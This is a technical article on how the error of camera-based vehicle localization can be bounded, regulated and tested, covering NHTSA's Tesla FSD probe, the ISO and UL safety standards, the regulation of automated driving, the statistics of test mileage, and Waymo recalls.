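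NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's summary opening that analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including one death and one injury, and lists six more incidents to analyze. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

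On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), with answers due by 12 August. No recall or closure of the investigation had become public by early December. An AI-written news article of 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), still describes the investigation as under way.

Several of NHTSA's questions also apply to a localization monitor. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction to visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and to disengage. A monitor that warns the driver a tenth of a second after detecting glare is still too late if detection took five seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 153 metres.

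The letter also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Making the alert less noticeable makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a real warning.

Glare can hide lane lines and landmarks together, so a car that loses its map position this way may also be unable to steer by the lines. In ordinary darkness, by contrast, headlights may show the road well enough to drive on while most of the mapped building corners stay dark. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear, such as darkness when it has headlights. A check designed for glare and fog could therefore pass a night image that is useless for localization.

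Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. An operator of a map-based system could avoid this gap by recording the protection level, the number of matches, the image quality and every alarm throughout each drive, including uneventful ones.

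## What standards and regulations require

NHTSA questioned Tesla after the crashes, whereas safety standards and approval rules are meant to make manufacturers answer such questions before a car is on the road. None of the main standards or rules sets a limit in metres for camera-based position error. The manufacturer has to find the hazards, choose its own limits and justify them.

### Five safety standards

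ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how common the driving situation is) and controllability (C1 to C3, how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table, with 10 giving D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B, 7 giving A, and lower sums requiring only ordinary quality management.

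In camera localization, a malfunction could be a broken image sensor, a corrupted map file or a programming error that swaps two landmarks. A higher ASIL requires stricter methods of design, testing and review. ASIL D also has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. This figure matches Ford's requirement for localization, but it applies to parts such as chips and memory, not to a matcher that runs as designed and picks the wrong pole.

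ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken. These occur when the function isn't good enough for the situation or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The standard calls the weakness in the design a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it, such as glare, darkness or missing landmarks, a triggering condition. Engineers have to search for triggering conditions, reduce the risk from known ones, and test for unknown ones. They also have to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, but the standard doesn't specify a numerical limit.

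ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI components, such as a network that detects poles or matches features. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the component after release. For a car that will drive at night, the data therefore have to cover night streets adequately. The developer decides how many night images are adequate and how many missed poles are acceptable.

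The last two standards concern the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where nobody has to. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) sets out what must go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the argument still holds on the road. For localization, one indicator could be how often the true error exceeds the protection level, though neither document sets an acceptable rate.

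These standards are voluntary unless a law, permit or contract relies on them. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial English guide, lists Chinese counterparts to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also lists a planned standard for automated driving that would accompany both.

### One wrong pole, from hazard to evidence

Suppose a mid-size driverless car travels at 50 km/h at night on a two-way street without lane lines. The only landmark on its map that fixes its sideways position is an unlit lamp post 4 metres to the right of the lane's centre. Since the map was made, the city has put up a signpost half a metre closer to the road than the lamp post. The headlights light up the signpost but not the lamp post, so the software matches the signpost to the mapped lamp post and calculates that the car is half a metre too far to the right. It then steers the car half a metre to the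 left, towards oncoming traffic.

The hazardous event is a head-on collision, which can kill at this speed, so the severity is S3. If the car spends more than a tenth of its operating time on streets with oncoming traffic, the exposure is E4. Nobody in the car can take over, and an oncoming driver has little time to swerve, so the controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. With a supervising driver who usually corrects the steering, engineers might argue for C2 and ASIL C. On a freeway, the same error is within the 0.72-metre limit for a mid-size car under Ford's formulas, so engineers have to rate each driving situation separately.

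An ASIL applies only to malfunctions, such as a memory fault that swaps the two posts. Nothing malfunctions in the example, so it falls under ISO 21448, which assigns no ASIL. Because both cases produce the same wrong position and the same danger, engineers usually set one safety goal for both: the car must not leave its lane because of a wrong position.

The safety goal needs a time limit for detecting and responding to a position error. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3-metre lane has 0.55 metres to spare on each side, so a 0.5-metre error leaves 5 centimetres for everything else. If the car moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the system has about one second to respond.

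The triggering condition combines darkness, a mapped post without a light, an unmapped post nearby that reflects headlights, and no lane lines. Suppose 30% of the car's driving hours are at night, and it passes ten such pairs of posts per hour of night driving, or three per hour of driving overall. If darkness hides the mapped post half the time, and the matcher accepts the wrong post in a fifth of those cases, the car makes 0.3 wrong matches an hour. To keep undetected errors within 10⁻⁸ per hour, its checks could miss at most one wrong match in 30 million, even if the entire localization error budget were allotted to this hazard.

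No single check is likely to be that good, so the engineers have to make the situation rarer. If a new survey adds all but one in a thousand of the missing posts to the map, and the matcher then tells each pair apart, the checks may miss one wrong match in 30,000. The requirements could then look like this:

| Part of the system | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Show every post within 1 m of a mapped post | Independent survey of sample streets |
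| Pole detector | Detect unlit posts from 15 m away at a stated rate | Night images from streets not used in training |
| Monitor | Withdraw the position within 0.5 s if the sideways bound, allowing for one wrong pole, exceeds 0.44 m | Wrong matches inserted into recorded night drives |
| Route planner | Avoid streets at night where a single landmark fixes the sideways position | Automatic check of every planned route |
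| Fleet operation | Record every large disagreement between camera and lidar | Regular review, with changes to the map or the limits |

The local-street limit for a mid-size car is 0.44 metres after allowing for heading error. On this street at night, with only one pole to measure from, the protection level is infinite, so the monitor would always withdraw the position. The car therefore needs another source for its sideways position to use this street at night.

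The engineers chose all the numbers in this example. A competitor could follow all five standards and still choose 10⁻⁷ per hour, or argue that a 0.5-metre error is tolerable because the car's lidar would detect oncoming traffic.

### The law in December 2026

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | General safety level |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due to enter into force on 30 January 2027 | No unreasonable risk |
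| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Approved, but each country has to bring it into its own law | No unreasonable risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | No unreasonable risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | At least that of careful and competent human drivers |
| US federal law | No dedicated safety standard for automated driving systems | – |
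| China's GB 44721-2026 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | At least that of a qualified and attentive driver |

The UN rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, approved both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition of approvals. The United States, Canada and China have joined only the 1998 agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

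Regulation No. 185 was legally still a draft in early December, although news reports described the rules as adopted in June. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day.

The UN rules rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road. WP.29's session report, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), contrasts this approach with strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, confirms that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. Regulation No. 157, an older UN rule for automated lane keeping, comes closer to limiting localization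 error because it requires the car's tyres to stay inside the lane markings, but it sets no limit on the error in the car's position estimate.

Some general duties still matter for localization at night. According to Sidley, the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including its lighting. A company that had surveyed its streets only by day would therefore have to exclude night driving or justify including it. The manufacturer must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would make manufacturers document the limits of each simulation tool. If a simulator renders darkness but not light reflected from signs, it can't reproduce the wrong-pole hazard, and the manufacturer should document that limit.

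The UN rules do not prohibit localization with a map. They require the system to perform the driving task in "real time", but this does not rule out using stored data. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, draft guidance from November 2026 allows the system to combine sensor data with context such as maps, though the guidance isn't binding.

The EU already has its own approval rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended. Under these rules, an authority has to approve a type of fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The original text gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target for the whole vehicle. At an average of 30 mph, that is about fifteen times looser than the aviation-based target that Ford's researchers started from. A manufacturer could derive a localization requirement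 from the EU target in the same way Ford's researchers did from theirs, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a method.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which it will use to decide whether to authorize vehicles. The Act contains no technical limits. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives, so it would be responsible if a vehicle used the wrong pole to locate itself, even if the company had bought the map from a supplier.

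The United States has no federal approval step. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Sidley reports that, as of March 2026, none of these standards dealt specifically with automated driving systems. The United States voted for the UN's technical regulation in June. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country then decides whether to incorporate all or part of it, and must give written notice if it can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

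China has gone further towards fixed tests. Its standard GB 44721-2026 is mandatory for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks, but doesn't cover automated parking. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the authorities published the final text around the start of September. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* adds that inspectors review the manufacturer's safety file and confirm its claims with third-party tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told a UN working group that the national rules build on the UN draft and are more detailed. The official summary of these requirements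 mentions no limit on position error.

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law could affect night driving more directly by requiring manufacturers to ensure that nobody can activate automated driving outside the conditions they designed it for. If a car's map supported localization on a street only by day, the software would have to block automated driving there after dark.

### Numerical rules in aviation, satellite receivers and mobile networks

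Numerical limits on position error exist elsewhere, most fully in aviation. Reid, Neish and Manning describe how three organizations share the work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets how reliable a position must be in each phase of flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration runs WAAS, which sends aircraft GPS corrections and integrity data. RTCA, a standards body, specifies how receivers must use these data. For an approach in which the pilot decides at a height of 60 metres whether to land, the alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 10 metres vertically, with a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach.

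Replacing these limits with 0.44 metres would be easy, but the risk figure would be hard to adapt because it depends on knowing how often each satellite fails and how large its errors can be. Ground stations continuously monitor the few dozen satellites that serve every aircraft, but nobody monitors a city's hundreds of thousands of posts and building corners in this way. A post's reliability as a landmark also depends on the light, the lens and the matching software, so one car's failure rate may not apply to another's.

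European standard EN 16803 covers satellite receivers in road vehicles. Test engineers record satellite signals during real drives and replay them to receivers in a laboratory. They can therefore test every receiver with the same blocked and reflected signals and compare its position errors with the known route. The standard defines how to test receivers and report the results, while the accuracy a receiver needs depends on its use.

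Replay tests are of limited use for cameras because a recorded image already contains the effects of the camera that took it. If that camera overexposed a sign, replaying the image can't show whether a camera with a shorter exposure would have kept the sign's edges sharp. Mounting height and headlights also affect the image. Engineers can use recorded drives to compare two matching programs for the same camera, but they would have to drive the route again to compare two cars.

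Mobile networks provide the third example. As Saleh and colleagues note, the standards organization 3GPP included an integrity framework for cellular positioning in its Release 18. Its earlier framework for satellite positioning shows the principle. For each source of error, such as a satellite's clock, the network sends a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ from which the receiver computes a bound:

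$$B=\mu+K\sigma$$

$$P\big(\text{error}>B\text{ for longer than the time to alert}\mid\text{no warning}\big)\le R+A$$

Here $A$ is the risk that the receiver allots to this source, and $K$ is the corresponding number of standard deviations. $R$ is the residual risk of a fault that the network has not warned about. If the mean is 0.05 metres, the standard deviation is 0.10 metres and the allotted risk is 10⁻⁷, then $K$ is 5.33 and the bound is 0.58 metres.

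The framework provides a common data format, but each application must still set its own alert limit and total permitted risk. Saleh and colleagues explain that the permitted risk should come from a hazard analysis, which the ISO standards cover.

Of the three, this format would be the easiest to adapt. A map company could send a mean, a standard deviation and a warning flag for each landmark, and flag the lamp post when it learns of the new signpost. But the company could provide assurance only about the landmark's position in the map. The car maker would have to estimate the risk that a particular car mistakes one post for another at night, and the formula's result would be no more reliable than that estimate.

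### Should regulators set a number?

The main argument for a numerical standard is that without one, manufacturers set their own limits on localization error. One company could allow an error of 0.44 metres and another 1 metre on the same street, and each could argue that the risk is reasonable. An authority would need specialists to judge which argument is sound. A common limit would make the claims comparable. It would also help suppliers, since a map company can't know how precisely it must map poles until someone has divided the total allowed error between the map and the camera. In aviation, the rules specify each party's responsibilities.

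Federal vehicle standards in the United States must be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, so a safety case alone would fit poorly into that system. If NHTSA ever wrote a localization standard, the standard would need measurable requirements.

Manufacturers can argue against a fixed limit because the precision a car needs depends on its design. A car that follows a path on its map may need 0.44 metres on a local street, while a car that steers by painted lines needs its map position only to tell which lane it is in. A limit strict enough for the first would burden the second without making it safer. Lane widths also vary from road to road. Draft UN guidance is similarly flexible about the general safety level. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the "competent and careful" driver is a technology-neutral comparison, and no single way of applying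 it is preferred in advance.

Testing is the more serious obstacle. An authority could check in a few days whether 95% of a car's position errors stay below 0.15 metres, but no practical test drive is long enough to check a limit that the error may exceed only once in a hundred million hours. A rule limited to what inspectors can measure would therefore reward everyday accuracy and do almost nothing to address rare errors such as matching the wrong pole. A limit on the protection level has a different flaw, because a manufacturer can lower that level by assuming less noise or fewer faults.

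These objections count against a single universal figure in metres, but much less against a rule on how manufacturers state their own figures. Such a rule could require each manufacturer to declare an alert limit for every type of road, the permitted risk per hour, the faults and lighting conditions its protection level covers, and the measured rate at which errors exceeded that level. An authority could then see that one company's protection level allows for a wrong pole at night and another's doesn't. Each manufacturer would still choose its numbers, but it would have to defend them against its competitors'.

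There is time to add such a duty. The international motoring federation's statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. In November 2026, seven parties, including the EU, the United States and China, proposed a second phase of work on the rules, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Drafts of the first amendments would be due by January 2028 and of the last by January 2029. A Chinese standard could come sooner, since China already has a recommended standard for satellite positioning in cars and is preparing a companion for positioning that combines several sensors.

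## How much testing it takes to support a safety claim

Whether a regulator or the manufacturer sets the permitted risk, the manufacturer has to show that its cars stay within it. The most direct evidence is driving without a failure. If failures occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of driving $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ with 95% confidence, the cars have to drive until this chance has fallen to 5%:

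$$T=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. A single failure would raise the total to 474 million hours. The software and the map would also have to stay the same throughout, because a new version can fail in new ways. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to about 8 million hours at an average of 25 mph. Without any localization failures, they would support a claimed rate no lower than about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

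*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths and produced a better-known figure, 275 million miles. A fleet that drives this far without a death shows with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the American drivers' rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The figure applies to the whole car and uses human drivers as the benchmark. At the same speed, the 300 million hours needed for localization equal 7.5 billion miles, 27 times as far.

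A fleet needs the fewest test miles if it has no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would occur. In their slides *Receding Horizon Integrity*, Spenko and Joerger quote a figure of 11 billion miles from the same report for showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. They present this as a distance without failures, but it allows for the deaths that a real fleet would have. For the same test without any deaths, the formula gives only 344 million miles.

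*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, suggests shortening the test by using 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day on 250 days a year. They would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and the 300 million hours in 12. But while a fatal crash is obvious, a position error of half a metre can be detected only if the car carries a more accurate reference system.

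The RAND report proposes alternatives that include accelerated tests, simulation and mathematical models, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. Each requires less driving because it adds an assumption.

### Testing difficult conditions separately

Ordinary test drives consist mostly of easy hours. Engineers can instead test each condition separately and weight the results:

$$\lambda=\sum_c p_c\,\lambda_c$$

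Here $p_c$ is the share of driving hours in condition $c$, and $\lambda_c$ is the failure rate in that condition. The example below splits a total failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour equally among five conditions.

| Condition | Share of hours | Permitted failures per hour in it | Hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight or lit road | 80% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |
| Unlit road, many landmarks | 12% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million |
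| Dusk | 5% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 75 million |
| Low sun | 2% | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Unlit road, few landmarks | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |

The rare conditions need much less driving than before, but the easy condition needs more, and the total rises to 1.5 billion hours. The method therefore saves time only if engineers have other evidence of safety in the easy condition. The method is much better at finding failures. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours on unlit roads with few landmarks would appear only once in 100,000 hours of mixed driving.

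The calculation assumes that the list is complete and the shares are right. If fog is missing from the list, the tests provide no evidence about fog. The weighting also treats 10⁻⁸ as an average, so the darkest roads could be twenty times as risky. Reid and colleagues require 10⁻⁸ in all weather and traffic in which the car operates, and under that requirement every row needs 300 million hours.

### Inserting faults and changing the light

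A position becomes dangerous when a fault occurs and the monitor misses it. Engineers can measure the two separately and multiply them:

$$\lambda_{HMI}=\lambda_{fault}\times P_{miss}$$

It takes 3,000 hours of driving without a fault to show that faults occur less than once in 1,000 hours, and 300,000 faults without a miss to show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100,000. Engineers can't wait for that many faults on the road, so they insert them into recorded drives, for example by swapping two poles or moving a sign in the map. Together, the two tests support a rate of undetected faults below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same rate that 300 million hours of driving without an undetected fault would support. Each result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%. To raise the joint confidence to 95%, engineers need about 3,700 hours and 370,000 faults.

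The inserted faults have to be as hard to detect as real ones. Suppose that in 1% of real faults, the system matches a building's façade one window off, and the monitor misses half of these. Suppose also that the engineers didn't think to insert faults of this kind. The monitor then misses 0.5% of real faults. At one fault per 1,000 hours, the risk is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 500 times the target.

Spenko and Joerger avoid this assumption for wrong matches by giving the monitor no credit for catching them:

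$$P(\text{HMI})\le 1-P(CA)+P(\text{HMI}\mid CA)\,P(CA)$$

$CA$ means that every match is correct. The bound is safe, but it cannot be lower than the probability of a wrong match, so for a camera it would usually be far above 10⁻⁸.

Night drives take time to collect, but engineers can add to them by relighting daytime recordings or simulating the whole scene. Changing the lighting doesn't change the car's true position, so errors are easy to measure. This approach assumes that artificial darkness causes the same localization errors as real darkness. If the renderer leaves out lens flare, the tests provide no evidence about its effects, however many hours are simulated.

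Engineers can check the renderer by driving some of the streets at night and comparing the errors with those in the relit versions. This works for common errors, but 1,000 hours of night driving are too few to check whether the renderer reproduces a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours. Relighting also adds no new places, so every version of a street has the same poles and parked cars.

### Estimating errors too rare to observe

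Another approach is to measure moderately large errors and extrapolate. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, often describes the errors above a high threshold $u$ with a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(e>x)=P(e>u)\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\beta$ and shape $\xi$ come from the data. A larger $\xi$ means very large errors are more common, and at $\xi=0$ the formula becomes an exponential decay.

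Suppose 1% of errors exceed 0.15 metres and $\beta$ is 0.03 metres. The probability of an error exceeding 0.44 metres, the local-street limit for a mid-size car, is then 6 × 10⁻⁷ if $\xi$ is 0 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ if $\xi$ is 0.2. In a test of 10,000 independent positions, only 100 errors would exceed 0.15 metres, and the standard error of $\xi$ would be about 0.1. It would therefore be hard to tell the two values of $\xi$ apart, although the risk is over seventy times higher when $\xi$ is 0.2.

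The extrapolation also assumes that the largest errors have the same causes as the moderate ones. Blur might cause errors of both 0.20 and 0.40 metres, but a match to the wrong window causes an error of 3 metres, and the smaller errors provide no information about how often that happens.

Overbounding replaces the real error distribution with a simpler, more pessimistic one. According to *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025), the Gaussian overbound is the normal distribution with the smallest standard deviation $\delta$ that satisfies

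$$\Phi(x/\delta)\ge G(x)\ \text{ for } x<0,\qquad \Phi(x/\delta)\le G(x)\ \text{ for } x\ge 0$$

where $G(x)$ is the share of real errors no larger than $x$, counting errors to one side as negative, and $\Phi$ is the same share for a standard normal distribution. The bound therefore puts at least as much probability in each tail as the real errors do.

Gaussian overbounds are useful because they still hold when errors are added together. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that engineers can bound each error separately and combine the bounds into a protection level. This requires the errors to be independent and, in the basic method, to have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* uses such bounds for lidar landmarks, whose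 errors aren't normally distributed.

Using a normal overbound widens the protection level. Suppose 99% of a measurement's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 metres and the other 1% have one of 0.40 metres. The normal overbound has to use 0.40 metres for all of them, which gives a bound of 2.29 metres at a risk of 10⁻⁸. Modelling the two groups separately gives 1.96 metres. Ignoring the group with the larger errors gives 0.57 metres, which is too small.

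*Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) also reports that closer-fitting bounds reduce protection levels. Other satellite-navigation researchers, cited in *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation* (2026), have modeled errors with a normal distribution for the core and a Pareto distribution for the tail. But however closely an overbound fits the data, it is an assumption beyond the largest observed error. A camera would also need a separate overbound for each kind of light.

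### Knowing the true position

All of these methods except pure simulation need a reference system that measures the car's true position. The difference between the car's estimate and the reference includes the errors of both. If the reference is off by 0.10 metres, a real error of 0.35 metres can look like 0.25 and pass the local-street limit of 0.29. To rule this out, engineers would have to count every difference above 0.19 metres as a failure, which would fail many estimates that are within the limit. With a reference accurate to 0.03 metres, they could set the threshold at 0.26.

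Test cars commonly get their reference position from corrected satellite positioning combined with a precise inertial sensor, which can be accurate to centimetres in the open. Satellite signals are poor between tall buildings and under dense trees, and streets like these are often also dark or full of structures that look alike. If engineers leave out stretches without a good reference, they remove some of the hardest streets from the test. For example, if those stretches make up 20% of driving hours and localization fails ten times as often there, the real failure rate is 2.8 times the measured one.

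Lidar matched to a survey map works under trees and at night, but it can't reveal errors in that map if the car uses the same one. To measure sideways errors, engineers could point a camera with a light straight down at the lane line, or survey reflective targets beside the road on streets without lines. Both methods work only on prepared streets, which again limits how varied the test can be.

The reference also fails occasionally. If it is wrong once in 10,000 hours, it produces 30,000 apparent failures in 300 million hours, and engineers have to investigate each one. Errors that the reference shares with the car are more dangerous, because nobody notices them.

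### How far published camera tests are from the target

The published tests of protection levels for cameras are tiny by comparison, and most were designed for a much higher risk.

| Work | Test | Risk the bound was designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Pavone | 1,214 images of objects on a table | 10% |
| Gupta and Gao | 4,441 images from one drive | 1% |
| Li and Waslander | Five drone flights | About 0.3% |
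| Zheng and colleagues | Drone flights and a drive of 295.5 metres | About 0.3% |
| Beyer Bruvik and colleagues | Simulated runway, no real images | 10⁻⁵ |
| Tian and colleagues, IM-GIV | One sports-field recording with inserted faults | 10⁻⁷ |

These risks are for a single position or image. Even if a car needed only one position an hour, a 1% risk would be a million times the target. Even if the bound had never failed and the images had been independent, the 4,441 images could only have shown a risk below one in 1,500. The two strictest figures, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, come from assumed fault rates and noise, not from counting failures.

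Gupta and Gao's formula also gives a protection level for a risk of 10⁻⁸, but that far into the tail, the result depends on the bell curves they chose to add up, not on anything they observed. Conformal prediction relies on calibration data instead, and would need about a hundred million independent samples to support a risk that low.

### A safety case for one route at night

A safety claim is easier to support if it covers only one route. Suppose ten mid-size driverless shuttles run a loop of local streets between 10 pm and 5 am. Each shuttle estimates its position using a camera and a map of lane lines, poles and signs, and a monitor compares that estimate with a lidar position. The main claim is that the position error exceeds 0.44 metres without a timely warning less than once in 10⁸ hours. The engineers assign half of this risk to faults that the monitor should catch and half to faults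 that defeat the monitor itself.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The camera gives a dangerously wrong position less than once in 2,000 hours | 6,000 night hours on the loop without one | The nights may not include every kind of weather |
| The monitor misses fewer than one in 100,000 of these | 300,000 faults inserted into night recordings, none missed | Real faults may be harder to detect |
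| Faults that mislead camera and lidar alike occur less than once in 200 million hours | Separate maps, clocks and mounts; a search for shared causes | No test drive is long enough to confirm it |
| After a warning, a shuttle stops safely from any point on the loop | Night-time stops along the whole loop, with the camera position switched off | A parked van may block the stopping place |

The ten shuttles can collect 6,000 hours in 86 nights, but they all meet the same weather each night, so for weather the sample size is closer to 86 than to 6,000. If a certain kind of weather occurs on 1% of nights, there is a 42% chance that none of the 86 nights includes it. Spreading the tests over a year would help cover more kinds of weather.

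The third sub-claim is the weakest. Confirming it by driving would take 600 million hours, twice as long as testing the whole system directly. The engineers therefore have to rely on the design, and their argument can't account for a shared cause of failure that nobody thought of. Even two maps surveyed separately will share an error if the city moves a sign after both surveys.

An operator could make a shared error less harmful, for example by limiting the car to 15 km/h and using lidar that detects kerbs and oncoming cars without the map. A position error of half a metre would then be less likely to cause a crash, so the operator could defend a looser limit on position errors. However, the service would be slow, and the operator would also have to support a claim about the lidar.

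### Keeping the evidence valid after launch

The test results apply to the loop as it was during those 86 nights. Suppose the city moves two posts a year, and each gives every passing shuttle a wrong position until someone corrects the map. If the operator surveys the loop once a week, a moved post stays uncorrected for half a week on average, which adds up to about 2% of the year for the two posts together. A shuttle that passes each spot twice an hour then gets about 0.04 wrong positions per hour on average, almost eighty times the rate in the first sub-claim.

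The fleet can reduce the number of wrong positions if the first shuttle to detect the disagreement removes the landmark from every shuttle's map. The two moved posts then cause two wrong positions in about 25,000 hours of driving a year, well within the claimed rate. If the stretch has too few landmarks left, the operator closes it at night until a new survey is done.

The operator also needs a rule for withdrawing the claim. If wrong positions occur on average once in 2,000 hours, the chance of four or more in a month of night driving is about 2%, so four in a month would be a strong reason to suspend the service. But the shuttles report only the faults that their monitor detects. To find the ones it misses, engineers have to recompute the positions for a random sample of drives using a separate reference.

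Engineers need to test the system again after a software update. They can run the night recordings through the new matcher and insert the 300,000 faults again, as long as the cameras and their settings haven't changed. Recordings they used to tune the new version no longer count as independent evidence.

### What recent recalls show

No developer of driverless cars appears to have published a safety case that gives a localization failure rate and the tests supporting it. Recall reports provide some evidence from real fleets, but the most relevant ones don't identify localization error as the cause.

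Some recalls of self-driving cars have involved maps. A Waymo recall of 672 vehicles, summarized in *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), covered earlier map software as well as driving software because the cars could fail to avoid a pole. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that restricted driving in certain weather and changed the cars' maps. Changing the maps was a quick way to narrow the operational design domain.

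Other Waymo recalls concern closed freeway lanes, the kind of temporary change that also makes a map outdated. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones by cars that had failed to recognize the zones or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. All 13 happened on only three days, with seven on 18 May. When many cars run the same software, one changed road can cause a failure in each car that passes, and a moved landmark could cause localization failures in the same way. Counting cars or miles therefore overstates the independent evidence.

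Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three followed another update on 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways. It was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

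Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the incidents were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, it would take two weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that an update had reduced the rate at all, and about 139 days to show a 90% reduction. Because the incidents come in clusters, both periods should be longer. Fixes for rare localization faults would take even longer to confirm.

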